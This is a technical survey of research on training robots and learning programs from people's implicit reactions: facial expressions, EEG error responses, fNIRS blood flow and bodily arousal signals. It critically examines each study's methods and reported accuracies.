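An error early in this chain affects every later step. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* describes an experiment in which two cameras filmed people working with a robot arm, and the software used the camera with the higher face-detection confidence. If neither camera's confidence reached 50%, the software recorded zero for every facial action unit. A relaxed face also produces values near zero, so the model would receive nearly the same input from someone who turned away as from someone who was calm.

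Head pose needs further processing because a nod is a change of pose over time. Cui and colleagues subtracted a running average from the pose to reduce the effect of where a person sat, then applied a Fourier transform to the last 50 frames. The transform measures how strongly a movement repeats at each frequency. Nodding twice a second produces a strong component at two cycles a second in the up-and-down rotation, and shaking the head produces one in the sideways rotation.

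Cui and colleagues pooled the video frames because thirty a second are too many for a small training set to support. They kept only the highest value of each feature in each group of consecutive frames. If the brow-lowering values in five frames are 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0, this method keeps the 3, whereas averaging would reduce it to 0.6. It therefore preserves brief expressions, some of which last less than half a second. A classifier then takes the pooled frames and outputs a reward or the probabilities of several possible rewards.

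### Fixed rewards and learned rewards

The simplest method is to classify a person's expression as an emotion and assign that emotion a fixed reward, such as +1 for happiness and −1 for anger. General expression classifiers already exist, so the developer needs no recordings of people reacting to the machine, but has to decide in advance what each expression implies about the machine's behaviour. A model can instead learn from examples which movements accompany good and bad outcomes. The developer no longer has to make that decision, but needs recordings of people reacting to outcomes of known value.

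In *Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016), a program controlling a simulated gripper had to choose the right grip for each object while one well-practised user watched. The user pressed a button to penalise mistakes and tried to make clear, repeatable expressions. The program learned to use the positions of 23 points on the user's brows and mouth to predict how much penalty was coming. In a test with 15 new objects, it needed an average of 137.4 button presses, compared with 623.6 for a program without the face data.

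The program's only input was the user's face, though, so it never learned which grip suited which object. It learned to try one grip after another until the user made a go-ahead expression, so the user was in effect choosing the grip.

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, combined the two approaches. They used named expressions, but first checked which ones correlated with liking. In a pilot with seven people and 30 computer-generated sketches, contentment and amusement correlated with higher ratings (r = 0.58 and 0.55), and concentration and sadness with lower ones (r = −0.58 and −0.41). They then recorded the expressions of 28 people looking at 334 sketches. The drawing program generates each sketch from 128 numbers. One network learned to predict people's expressions from those numbers, and another learned to adjust the numbers to improve the predicted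 expressions.

In a blind comparison, people preferred the adjusted program's sketches 2,843 times and the original's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. These deliberate choices are stronger evidence than a rise in smiling would be. Individual readings of facial expressions were still unreliable. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws, at their own face on the screen, or at a scribble. People's expressions also grew sadder during a session as they saw more sketches.

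*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated a small robot car learning to navigate a maze from an observer's facial expressions. A general classifier sorted the expressions into eight categories, with fixed rewards of +1 for happiness and −1 for anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness. The car learned even though the classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. Random errors at this rate weaken the signal without reversing it. An action that always pleases the observer earns an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 instead of 1. A person who smiles when frustrated is a worse problem, because even a perfect classifier would then give the wrong reward every time.

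The method also limits its dependence on the observer. It learns one estimate, Q, of the long-term task reward for each action and another, H, of the person's approval, and picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(state, action) + α_h H(state, action)

The weight on human feedback, α_h, shrinks at every step, so the feedback speeds up early learning and then has less influence. Arakawa and colleagues measured the benefit only with simulated observers, who approved whenever the program moved closer to its goal. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, cautions that simulated feedback may not represent real people, whose feedback tends to be positive and changes over time.

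Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recorded far more faces for *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a character in a Super Mario game by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the character, but only the key presses did. After exclusions, the dataset contained about 207,000 key presses, each with two seconds of video around it. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the video which key the person had pressed.

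The network was 66% accurate on people who weren't in its training data. Accuracy was 70% for people who believed their expressions counted, 73% for people who could see how they ranked against the friends or relatives training beside them, and 78% for people in both situations. The instructions and the competition made faces more expressive, so the 70% and 78% partly reflect posed expressions.

Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded sessions with predicted approval in place of the key presses. When prediction accuracy was lower, the character learned little more than it did from random feedback. At the highest accuracy, it reached a score of around 10, compared with around 20 when it learned from the actual key presses, treated only as positive or negative. The replay kept the times of the key presses, so the network never had to detect whether a reaction had occurred.

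### Observers with money at stake

Cui and colleagues wanted to read people who weren't trying to teach. In their framework, EMPATHIC, R_H stands for the person's hidden reward function. If x is a reaction and τ is the series of states and actions the person has watched, the reaction occurs with probability

Ξ(x | τ, R_H)

The machine observes x and τ and must act to maximise the total of R_H. Learning how reactions relate to rewards requires examples with known rewards, but R_H is hidden by definition. Cui and colleagues worked around this by paying people so that they would want what the experimenters had specified.

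Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a bus drive around a grid in a game called Robotaxi. They earned $6 for each passenger it picked up and lost $1 for each roadblock and $5 for each parked car it hit. They started with $12 in poker chips and gained or lost chips after each session. The researchers told them that they were recording their reactions for research, but not that a machine would learn from those reactions. The bus switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so everyone saw it do both well and badly.

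The network's input is a run of 13 pooled frames, starting at the event. Each contains 35 action-unit features and 54 head-motion features. One layer compresses all the action-unit features to 64 numbers and another compresses the head-motion features to 32. The remaining layers turn these 96 numbers into probabilities for the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5. Training minimises

loss = −log p(correct reward) − λ₁ log p(correct sign) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖

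The second term penalises confusing negative rewards with positive ones. Suppose the bus hits a roadblock and the network gives the correct answer, −1, a probability of 30%. If it gives 50% to −5 and 20% to +6, negative rewards total 80%, and with λ₁ = 2 the term is about 0.45. If it gives 50% to +6 and 20% to −5, the term rises to 1.39. The first term is the same in both cases. In the third term, a records which gestures, such as frowns, nods and eye-rolls, two of the researchers had marked in the video, and o is the network's prediction of those marks. Predicting them lets the network learn more from a small dataset.

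The network never sees the game. A separate step combines its readings with the record of what the bus did. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object. If m is one of these rankings, q the event and x the reaction, then

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) · P(m)

The formula assumes that a reaction provides no evidence about which ranking is right unless the event is also known. For example, the system can't use a smile to tell whether passengers or parked cars are valuable until it knows which of them the bus has just hit.

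Suppose all six rankings start at 17%. The bus hits a parked car, and the network estimates a 20% chance that the observer's face is a response to a reward of +6, a 30% chance for −1 and a 50% chance for −5. The method multiplies each ranking's probability by the estimate for the reward that ranking assigns to parked cars, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The true ranking rises to 25%. The bus then picks up a passenger, and the estimates are 60% for +6, 25% for −1 and 15% for −5. The true ranking rises to 41%, which makes it the most probable of the six, though neither reading was very certain.

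To find out how much information the faces contained, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched recordings of the observers beside a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by value. Their rankings were scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is in the wrong order, and 0 on average for guesses. The researchers averaged 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. Their individual averages ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the best was clearly above chance.

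The network also beat chance on episodes that Cui and colleagues had held out of training (p = 0.0024, or 0.0207 without the gesture marks). These p-values make luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how accurate the rankings were. The held-out episodes came from the same 17 people as the training episodes. The network tended to do badly with the observers whom the researchers had found hard to read, so some people may show little on their faces.

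A live test used ten new people. After each event, the bus updated the probability of each possible ranking and followed the best policy for the most probable one. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and significantly more in eight. In seven sessions, the rankings that lead to the best behaviour ended up most probable, but only three of those sessions ended with little uncertainty. Because of the pandemic, the participants were friends of the researchers, who watched at home without pay or practice. The result is encouraging because the lack of pay probably weakened their reactions, but ten sessions is a small sample.

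Cui and colleagues also tried the network on a real robot arm sorting drinks cans from other objects. Fourteen of the original observers each watched seven of eight prepared movements. The researchers averaged the network's readings over each movement and then over all observers, and the resulting ranking of the movements agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). Movements involving a can took the top three places, but another can movement ranked sixth, behind ones involving a bottle and a box. Averaging over a group removes much of the noise in individual faces, but a household robot with one owner would have no group to average over.

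The gesture annotations are also evidence against giving each expression a fixed reward. Smiles were common in Robotaxi but were not strongly associated with good or bad events, while frowns were associated with losses and nods with gains. Reactions to losing $1 and $5 looked similar. When Cui and colleagues started the update with 90% belief in a ranking that swapped these two losses (roadblocks and parked cars), it had more trouble recovering than from any other starting point they tried. Facial expressions may show that something went wrong but not how badly. Psychologists also disagree about how far expressions reveal emotions.

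### Matching a reaction to its cause

In Robotaxi, gestures typically began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Reactions can also be slow to end. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, people began to react an average of half a second after a robot dropped a box, but went on reacting for 11.8 seconds. If the robot does something else in that time, the person's face still shows their reaction to the box.

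TAMER, the method that Li and colleagues used in the museum, spreads each piece of feedback over several recent actions. Its designers, Knox and Stone, used a probability density f for the delay between an action and the feedback on it. If an action began b seconds before the feedback and ended e seconds before it, its share of the credit or blame is

c = ∫ f(t) dt, from e to b

The grimace at the wine glass came 0.8 seconds after the robot knocked it, 0.5 seconds after the robot stopped and 0.3 seconds after it began to back away. If 60% of reaction delays are between 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, 25% are between 0.3 and 0.5, and 5% are shorter, then the movement that hit the glass gets a reward of −0.60, the stop gets −0.25 and the retreat gets −0.05.

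The density needn't match the real delays exactly. Arakawa and colleagues simulated observers whose feedback arrived zero, one or two steps late with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. Their program assumed that all three delays were equally likely, and still learned faster than the alternatives. When a standard learning program added the same late feedback directly to its reward, it did no better than it did without feedback. But the simulated observers never reacted early. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), a collection of people's reactions to videos of robot and human failures, includes faces that change gradually while a robot wobbles before falling. TAMER's density covers only positive delays, so it would attribute such a reaction to whatever the robot did before the wobble.

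EMPATHIC instead lets a network learn from a time window around each event. Cui and colleagues tried windows that opened before the event, but the best settings they found used one that opened at the event itself. The system therefore misses most anticipation, apart from earlier head movements that the Fourier transform picks up. It also has to wait for the window to close before it can interpret the reaction.

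Windows work only if events are far enough apart. Cui and colleagues also tried to train networks to judge every action, for example by whether it was the best one available, and none did better than predicting the average. They suspect overlapping windows were the cause. Two consecutive actions come with almost the same video, but one may be right and the other wrong, so the network is trained on nearly identical faces with opposite labels.

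A robot that only needs to notice its own mistakes can ignore brief facial reactions. The algorithm in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* classifies the 17 action-unit values every third of a second and weights each result by the classifier's confidence. If the last 11 weighted results add up to at least 6, it reports an error and traces it back to the first suspicious moment in the window. Because it waits for a sustained reaction, it typically detected errors 3.25 seconds after they happened, and it still raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. It missed no errors among 19 people, but the researchers had left four others out of its training data. Two of them had shown no visible reaction, and two had reacted even when the robot picked things up correctly.

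Delay models don't help when the person is reacting to something other than the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed in *Signal or 'Noise'* that people waiting in a public hallway for a robot to make coffee also reacted to each other and their phones. The system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* uses information about the robot to rule out some such reactions, ignoring any that come more than three seconds after the robot last moved. If a reaction passes that check, the robot pauses and asks a neutral question, such as whether everything is going to plan. If the person says yes, the system temporarily raises its threshold for the next alarm.

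### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Accuracy depends heavily on whether the model has been trained on data from the person whose reactions it classifies. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) used recordings of 26 people talking to a robot that failed them three times in a row. People tended to look confused at first and frustrated later. Models trained separately for each person classified video frames as coming from before or after the first error with 93.5% accuracy, and identified which error, if any, a frame followed with 84.1% accuracy.

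These figures are probably too optimistic even for people whose data the models were trained on. Liu and colleagues shuffled each person's data before splitting it into training and test sets, so a test frame could be nearly identical to a neighbouring frame in the training set. Every frame before the first error also had one label, and every later frame had another. A model could therefore score well by detecting that someone had slumped in their chair over time. In a harder test, they trained the models only on calm frames and reactions to the first error, then tested them on the remaining calm frames and reactions to the second and third errors. Accuracy fell to 74.0% and varied widely between people.

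Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, tested both familiar and unfamiliar people. They filmed 30 people watching videos with and without failures, and had usable data from 25. An ordinary camera filmed each person from the front, while two infrared cameras on a neckband pointed up at the chin and cheeks. A network reconstructed the whole face from the infrared images as 52 movement values and three head angles. The wearer can turn and walk around without leaving the neckband cameras' view, but the device is sensitive to changes in lighting.

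Accuracy at detecting reactions to failure in new people was 65.8% with the neckband and 60.6% with OpenFace features from the front camera. Always answering "no failure" would have scored about 58%, so the front camera did little better. When the researchers trained a model on a random 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy rose to 84.7% for the neckband and 78.8% for OpenFace. Random selection may have raised these scores too, because one frame in 20, at 12 frames a second, leaves an average of 1.7 seconds between training frames. Most test frames would therefore be close in time to a training frame from the same video. Training on a few videos and testing on others would show how accurate the model can be after a short calibration session.

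The most recent benchmark, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), tests models only on people they were not trained on. Competitors received webcam recordings from the BAD dataset and had to tell whether each person was watching a failure or an uneventful video. The organisers' own model, a neural network trained directly on the images, averaged 50.4% over the two classes, where guessing gives 50%. A second task used roughly the two seconds before an outcome and asked whether the viewer expected things to end well or badly. The organisers' model ranked a random pair of clips correctly 56.4% of the time. Three teams entered, and each beat the organisers' model on at least one task, though its scores were low. The previous year's *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), on conversations with robots, received only two entries from nine registered teams.

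| Recordings | What the model had to tell apart | New people | Same person in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, museum visitors | Approval and disapproval at a key press | 66–78% | – |
| *Why the face?*, front camera with OpenFace | Failure and no failure | 60.6% | 78.8% |
| *Why the face?*, neckband | Failure and no failure | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, conversations | Before and after the first error | – | 93.5% |
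| *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, webcams | Failure and no failure | 50.4% | – |

The museum figures are the highest for new people, but that model had about 207,000 examples, many with posed expressions, and was always given the timing of the person's feedback. The webcam model had 1,319 clips from 36 people at their own computers, some of whom may not have been paying attention. The webcam test is more realistic for a robot with a new owner, though a larger dataset or a better model could raise the score.

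A weak reading of someone's reaction can still be useful if it only prompts a question. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, 14 people worked with a robot that watched for reactions and also accepted spoken reports, and another 14 worked with one that relied on spoken reports alone. The robot that watched for reactions caught every error, and in an assembly task it took 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 for the other robot. Facial movements prompted about 23% of its detections in that task and 46% in a packing task. The rest came from spoken remarks and reports.

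A person's answers to the robot's questions also label that person's reactions, and a model needs such labelled examples to get better at reading them. So far, the system uses the answers only to adjust its alarm threshold. Its developers suggest also retraining the model on the labelled reactions, so that a robot could start with a general model of faces and gradually adapt it to its owner.

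## Brain and body signals as rewards

Some people's faces hardly move when a robot makes a mistake, but their brains may still respond, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the response within about half a second. Researchers have used such responses to correct and train robots since about 2010, mostly in laboratories with people who sat still and watched for errors. Blood flow in the brain, pulse and sweating also change when people react to something, but more slowly, and some of these signals reveal little about whether the person approves.

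### What EEG records

EEG measures tiny voltage differences between points on the scalp, which arise when large groups of neurons near the brain's surface are active together. The skull blurs these voltages, so each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from a wide area. Blinks and jaw movements produce much larger voltages than the brain does. EEG's advantage is that it typically takes hundreds of readings a second, enough to follow a response that lasts a fraction of a second.

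When someone notices an error, the voltage over the front and middle of the head rises and falls in a characteristic pattern called the error-related potential. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) describe a dip about 200 milliseconds after the error, a peak at about 300 and another dip at about 400. The timing varies with the task. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) found the main peak at about 300 milliseconds and the main dip at about 500.

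People produce this response to their own mistakes. According to the review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022), they also produce it when they interact with or watch a machine that makes a mistake. If the robot's owner had been wearing electrodes when the gripper hit the wine glass, most of the response would probably have passed before the grimace appeared at 0.8 seconds.

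The brain's response to an error is easiest to see in an average over many errors. Suppose an error adds 5 microvolts (millionths of a volt) to a signal that otherwise fluctuates by 20. Averaging n recordings shrinks the unrelated fluctuations by a factor of √n, so averaging over 100 errors would reduce them to 2 microvolts, well below the size of the response. A robot that has just hit a glass has only one recording, in which the fluctuations are four times as large as the response. Even so, *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014), a review of more than a decade of work, found consistent evidence that software can detect the response from a single event.

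### Decoding one event

The decoder that Vukelić and colleagues built is typical. People watched a simulated robot arm move a block towards a target, while a green arrow showed them the correct direction. The software removed 50 Hz mains interference from the brain signal and kept only frequencies between 1 and 10 Hz. It then cut out the recording from 0.2 seconds before each movement began to 1 second after, and subtracted the average voltage before the movement so that all the pieces had the same baseline. The decoder used the readings from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the movement began. At 250 readings a second, that is 150 readings from each of 20 electrodes, or 3,000 numbers per movement.

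Many decoders next apply a spatial filter, which combines the electrodes into a few cleaner signals. If x₁(t) to xₙ(t) are the voltages at the n electrodes, each new signal is a weighted sum

s(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

A common method, xDAWN, picks the weights that make the average error response stand out most from everything else in the recording. A simple classifier can then convert features of these signals, f₁, f₂ and so on, into a probability:

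P(error) = σ(b + v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …)

Training on labelled examples sets b and the weights v. A neural network can instead learn the filters and the classifier together. EEGNet, a small network that many of these researchers use, applies learned frequency filters, then learned electrode weights, and finally turns the result into a probability.

Vukelić and colleagues compared EEGNet with simpler classifiers using the AUC, the chance that a decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher error probability than a randomly chosen correct movement. Guessing gives 0.5. EEGNet scored 0.91 with electrodes that need conductive gel and 0.84 with dry ones, which are much quicker to put on. Two linear classifiers scored about 0.75 to 0.77 with the full gel system and 0.67 to 0.68 with the dry one. Nine people wore the gel system and seven others wore the dry one, so differences between the two groups may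 explain part of the gap between the systems.

All these steps depend on knowing when the event happened. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues attached a switch to the underside of a robot's arm to record when the arm left the table, because a software signal was less precise. When a gripper drifts slowly towards a glass, there is no such moment to record, and a decoder that analyzes the wrong 600 milliseconds will miss the response.

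### Calibration and transfer

A decoder usually needs examples from the person who will use it, because error responses differ between people in strength and timing, and electrode placement varies between sessions. During a calibration session, the person watches a machine make planned errors, so the label of every recording is known in advance. In experiments by Iturrate and colleagues, participants watched about 350 movements, a fifth of them wrong, which took 25 minutes on average. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues calibrated their decoder with 50 trials, which took about nine minutes.

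A decoder trained on a person's responses to one task can work quite well for the same person on another. Iturrate and colleagues calibrated their decoders while a robot arm moved to targets above and below the centre, then used them without retraining for targets to the left and right. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from five people as they watched a program play three simple games. A decoder trained on Catch, in which a cart catches falling eggs, scored an AUC of 0.81 on Maze, compared with 0.89 for a decoder trained on Maze itself. A decoder trained on Wobble, in which a cursor moves along a line, scored only 0.69 on Maze, so the choice of calibration task matters. An owner could perhaps calibrate a household robot by watching a short game, if the game resembled housework closely enough.

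Decoders are less dependable on people they weren't trained on. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* tested each of 12 people with a decoder trained on the others. Most accuracies were between 70% and 90%, but some were barely above chance. A developer could ship a robot with such a decoder, but wouldn't know in advance which owners it would fail for.

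### Correcting and training robots

In 2010, *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* showed that a robot could learn from the brain activity of a person watching it. The researchers also classified different levels of error from single events, which suggests EEG might convey some information about how severe an error is. Later systems have mostly distinguished only between error and no error.

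Iturrate and colleagues ran some of the clearest demonstrations with live feedback. Twelve people took part in three tasks, which used a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. Participants knew the target, but the device was not given it and started each run by moving at random. After every movement, the decoder's output served as the reward.

The decoders were only 73–74% accurate, yet the real arm reached its target about 13 times in 100 movements, compared with about 2 in 100 when it moved at random. It did equally well with targets that hadn't appeared during calibration. As with the robot car that learned from facial expressions, occasional wrong rewards weakened the signal but didn't reverse it.

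A decoder might have reached this accuracy by detecting eye movements, since people follow the arm with their eyes. Iturrate and colleagues tested this by using the same features and type of classifier to identify the direction of the arm's movement. Accuracy was 49–52%, no better than chance, which is good evidence that the decoders were detecting people's judgements of the arm's movements.

In 2017, researchers in Bremen had people control a robot arm with hand gestures. The arm had to learn which gesture meant left, right or forward, and it was rewarded only when the decoder detected no error response. Seven people tested a simulated arm and seven a real one. The decoders' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct actions recognised) was 91% in simulation and 90% with the real arm. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because only one action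 in nine was wrong during calibration, so a decoder that never reported an error would have scored 89%.

In the Bremen study, missed errors did more harm than false alarms because each one rewarded a wrong action. The researchers therefore ran the decoder on two overlapping pieces of each recording and gave a reward only if neither contained an error response. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session. However, the researchers had already trained it on another person's gestures with perfect feedback.

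Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used error responses to correct a robot immediately instead of training it. A light showed the person which of two objects a Baxter robot should reach for, and the robot then moved its arm towards one of them. If the decoder reported an error, the robot switched to the other object. When the decoder was wrong, the person saw the robot keep a wrong choice or abandon a correct one, which produced a second error response that was often much easier to detect than the first. The researchers examined this second response only after the sessions, but a robot could use it to correct the mistake.

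Xu and colleagues wanted to reduce the time people spend watching a program learn. Their basic method penalises the program whenever a decoder detects an error response to one of its moves, and it needed about 2,070 responses per training run. In the improved version, people first watch 20 prepared games. A model learns from their responses which moves they consider right, and its output supplements the game's own reward during training. This version needed about 506 responses, 76% fewer, and the program learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain signals.

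Most of the 2,070 responses in the basic method cannot have come from people watching live. Each person watched each game for less than 15 minutes, and at one move every 1.5 seconds they could have seen at most 600 moves. The researchers also repeated every training run ten times, so they must have reused stored responses. The version with prepared games is more realistic because people could watch the moves it relies on.

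Xu and colleagues also compared EEG with explicit feedback. They asked online workers to press one key for each correct move in the maze and another for each wrong one. At the slowest speed, after the researchers excluded trials with few responses, workers labelled 74% of correct moves and 53% of wrong ones correctly. The EEG decoder averaged 70% for correct moves and 73% for wrong ones, so its advantage was in catching errors. But anonymous online workers may pay less attention than laboratory volunteers, and the comparison would be fairer if the same people had given both kinds of feedback.

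Vukelić and colleagues compared brain signals and key presses under more similar conditions, though with only three people in each group. Each person watched a simulated arm make 1,000 movements, while a network learned which movements they were likely to approve of. A new program then learned the task from a reward for reaching the target, and initially followed the network's suggestions when exploring. Its score combines success with the directness of the path:

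| Source of guidance | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.228 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.77 | 0.587 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.65 | 0.332 |
| EEG, decoder AUC 0.53 | 0.603 |
| Key presses, three people | 0.618–0.653 |
| The same people's key presses, with 30% reversed | 0.475–0.691 |

The decoder with an AUC of 0.53, close to guessing, produced the best of the three EEG results. If that is correct, something other than the person's judgement must have helped the program learn. But the table may have swapped the AUCs of 0.53 and 0.65. A swap would fit Vukelić and colleagues' explanation that the one poor result came from a participant whose brain responses were probably weak, and their statement that better decoders made learning less variable. Either way, three participants are too few to establish how accurate a decoder needs to be.

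In most of these experiments, an arrow, a light or a marked target showed participants what counted as an error, so the decoded response indicated a mismatch with the experimenters' instructions. The Bremen experiment with the real arm came closer to ordinary use because participants freely chose which gesture to make, although the meanings of the three gestures were fixed. A robot clearing a table would have to work for owners who have no single correct movement in mind.

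### A robot arm trained on stored responses

The simulated arm in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* had a harder task: moving a can to a marked spot without touching a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a loaf of bread. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The third version replaced that path score with a reward that was higher when the decoder considered an error less likely. These are the results from the last third of training:

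| Reward | Tasks completed | Path efficiency (higher is better) | Distance from ideal path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 54% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The researchers call the EEG and dense results comparable. Success rates varied widely between runs, so the 15-percentage-point difference might be partly chance, but the dense reward has the better average on every measure. The improvement over the sparse reward is much clearer.

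However, nobody watched the arm while it learned. The researchers took recordings from an earlier experiment, in which 12 people had watched a real robot make mistakes, and replayed them to the decoder as if they were live. They needed a rule for choosing between an error recording and a normal one after each simulated movement, but the paper doesn't explain it. If a program judged each movement and picked a recording to match, the arm was learning from the program's judgement, with the decoder adding realistic mistakes.

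The 12 people never saw this arm or these obstacles, so their recordings can't reflect a preference about its route. The recordings therefore don't support the researchers' suggestion that the arm took longer paths than the arm with the dense reward because people like a robot to keep well away from obstacles. Giving the decoded signal more weight improved learning, but this may only show that the rule for choosing recordings was a good guide to the task. The experiment is a useful test of whether an arm can learn from a reward with the error rate of a real EEG decoder. Finding out whether a person watching this arm would produce such a reward requires a live experiment, which the researchers name as future work.

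### Steering an image generator

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to tell whether someone was satisfied with an AI-generated image. The researchers hope to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with the nerve disease ALS. Ten healthy volunteers each read 130 prompts, looked at an image for each and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The volunteers then rated each image again, and the researchers dropped every trial in which the two ratings differed.

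The best decoder was a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of EEG recordings. It predicted the rating correctly 80.68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. EEGNet, trained from scratch on the small dataset, reached 70.20%. Accuracy was highest one to two seconds before the button press and fell as the press approached. Removing the electrodes over the front of the head reduced accuracy most, and removing those over the areas that control movement reduced it least. The timing and electrode results suggest that the decoder detected an evaluation and not just preparation to press a button.

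Dropping inconsistent ratings probably made the task easier, since it removed images people were undecided about. The researchers also used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before each button press. For someone who can't press a button, the system would need another way to find the right stretch of EEG. It would also need to be tested with the people it is meant for.

In the complete system, the decoder estimates the probability that the person is satisfied with an image. At 50% or more, the system keeps the image. Otherwise, a model that can process both text and pictures compares the image with the original prompt, looks for defects and writes a new prompt, and the generator tries again, up to five times. The EEG thus determines when to stop but contributes nothing about what to change. Five people judged the results, including these:

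| Image generator | Satisfied with first image | Satisfied with final image | Average rating out of 5, first and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3.3% | 27.6% | 2.56 and 3.08 |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39.1% | 80.5% | 3.31 and 4.01 |
| GPT-4o Image | 64.8% | 92.4% | 3.67 and 4.16 |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58.1% | 95.2% | 4.13 and 4.23 |

These gains are relative to the first image, not to the output of a system that revises images without EEG. The model that rewrites the prompts can detect errors in an image, such as six ice cubes where the prompt specified seven, and could have corrected them without EEG. Images also improved steadily over the five rounds, as they would if rewriting alone produced the gains. Zhang and colleagues could measure the contribution of EEG by running the same number of revisions without it, or by stopping at random.

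The final percentages are also surprisingly high for a decoder of this accuracy. People were dissatisfied with 41.9% of the first images from Doubao-seedream-4-0. A decoder that missed a fifth of those cases would have kept about 8% of all first images by mistake, so at most 92% of final images could have been satisfactory, but the reported figure is 95.2%. The decoder may have been better at detecting dissatisfaction than satisfaction, which could explain the difference. An appendix reports success rates of only 70–75% for the strongest generators on the same difficult prompts, which matches neither column of the table.

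### Blood flow and slower judgements

fNIRS measures brain activity indirectly, through blood flow. A headband shines near-infrared light through the forehead and detects how much comes back. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood that has given it up, so measuring at two wavelengths reveals changes in both. Active areas of the brain receive more oxygen-rich blood, but the change takes about five to seven seconds to show.

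This delay makes fNIRS unsuitable for stopping a gripper before it hits a glass. If the robot makes a movement every second, you can't tell from a single reading which movement caused the response. fNIRS is better suited to judging longer stretches of behavior, such as the past ten seconds of clearing the table. It also tolerates head movement better than EEG, which matters if the owner wants to walk around.

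*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether fNIRS can distinguish good performance from bad. Twenty-five people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. In the watching tasks, a program performed well until a random moment and then badly for the rest of the attempt. Classifiers received five- to seven-second pieces of the recording, each labelled with the performance at its end. The researchers didn't use the results to train a robot or program, so the study tests only the model that extracts feedback from brain signals.

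They report F1 scores, which combine how many bad stretches a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The chance levels were 0.50 for two levels of performance and 0.33 for three:

| Test | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Same people in training and test | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| New people, after fine-tuning on some of their data | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

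For new people, the classifiers were no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on a fifth of a person's data raised the average two-level score from about 0.49 to 0.55. Santaniello and colleagues report improvements of 17% for two levels and 41% for three, but these gains are relative to scores at or below chance. A household robot that relied on such a classifier after a short calibration would still be close to guessing.

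The higher scores for familiar people may be inflated for the same two reasons as Liu and colleagues' scores for faces. Neighbouring pieces of recording share most of their data, and a slow drift in the signal could look like a reaction. Testing on entirely separate attempts would reduce both problems.

Participants described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as boring, which Santaniello and colleagues think may have weakened the signals. This is a practical difficulty for any method that depends on someone watching a machine for long periods, because owners will soon stop paying attention to a robot that works well.

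### Pulse, sweat and pupils

Pulse, skin conductance and pupil size mainly reflect arousal, which is how alert or excited the body is. When something startles or thrills a person, nerves speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels in the fingers. The pupils widen, and sweat glands become more active, which makes the skin conduct electricity better, usually within a few seconds. None of these changes shows whether the event was good or bad.

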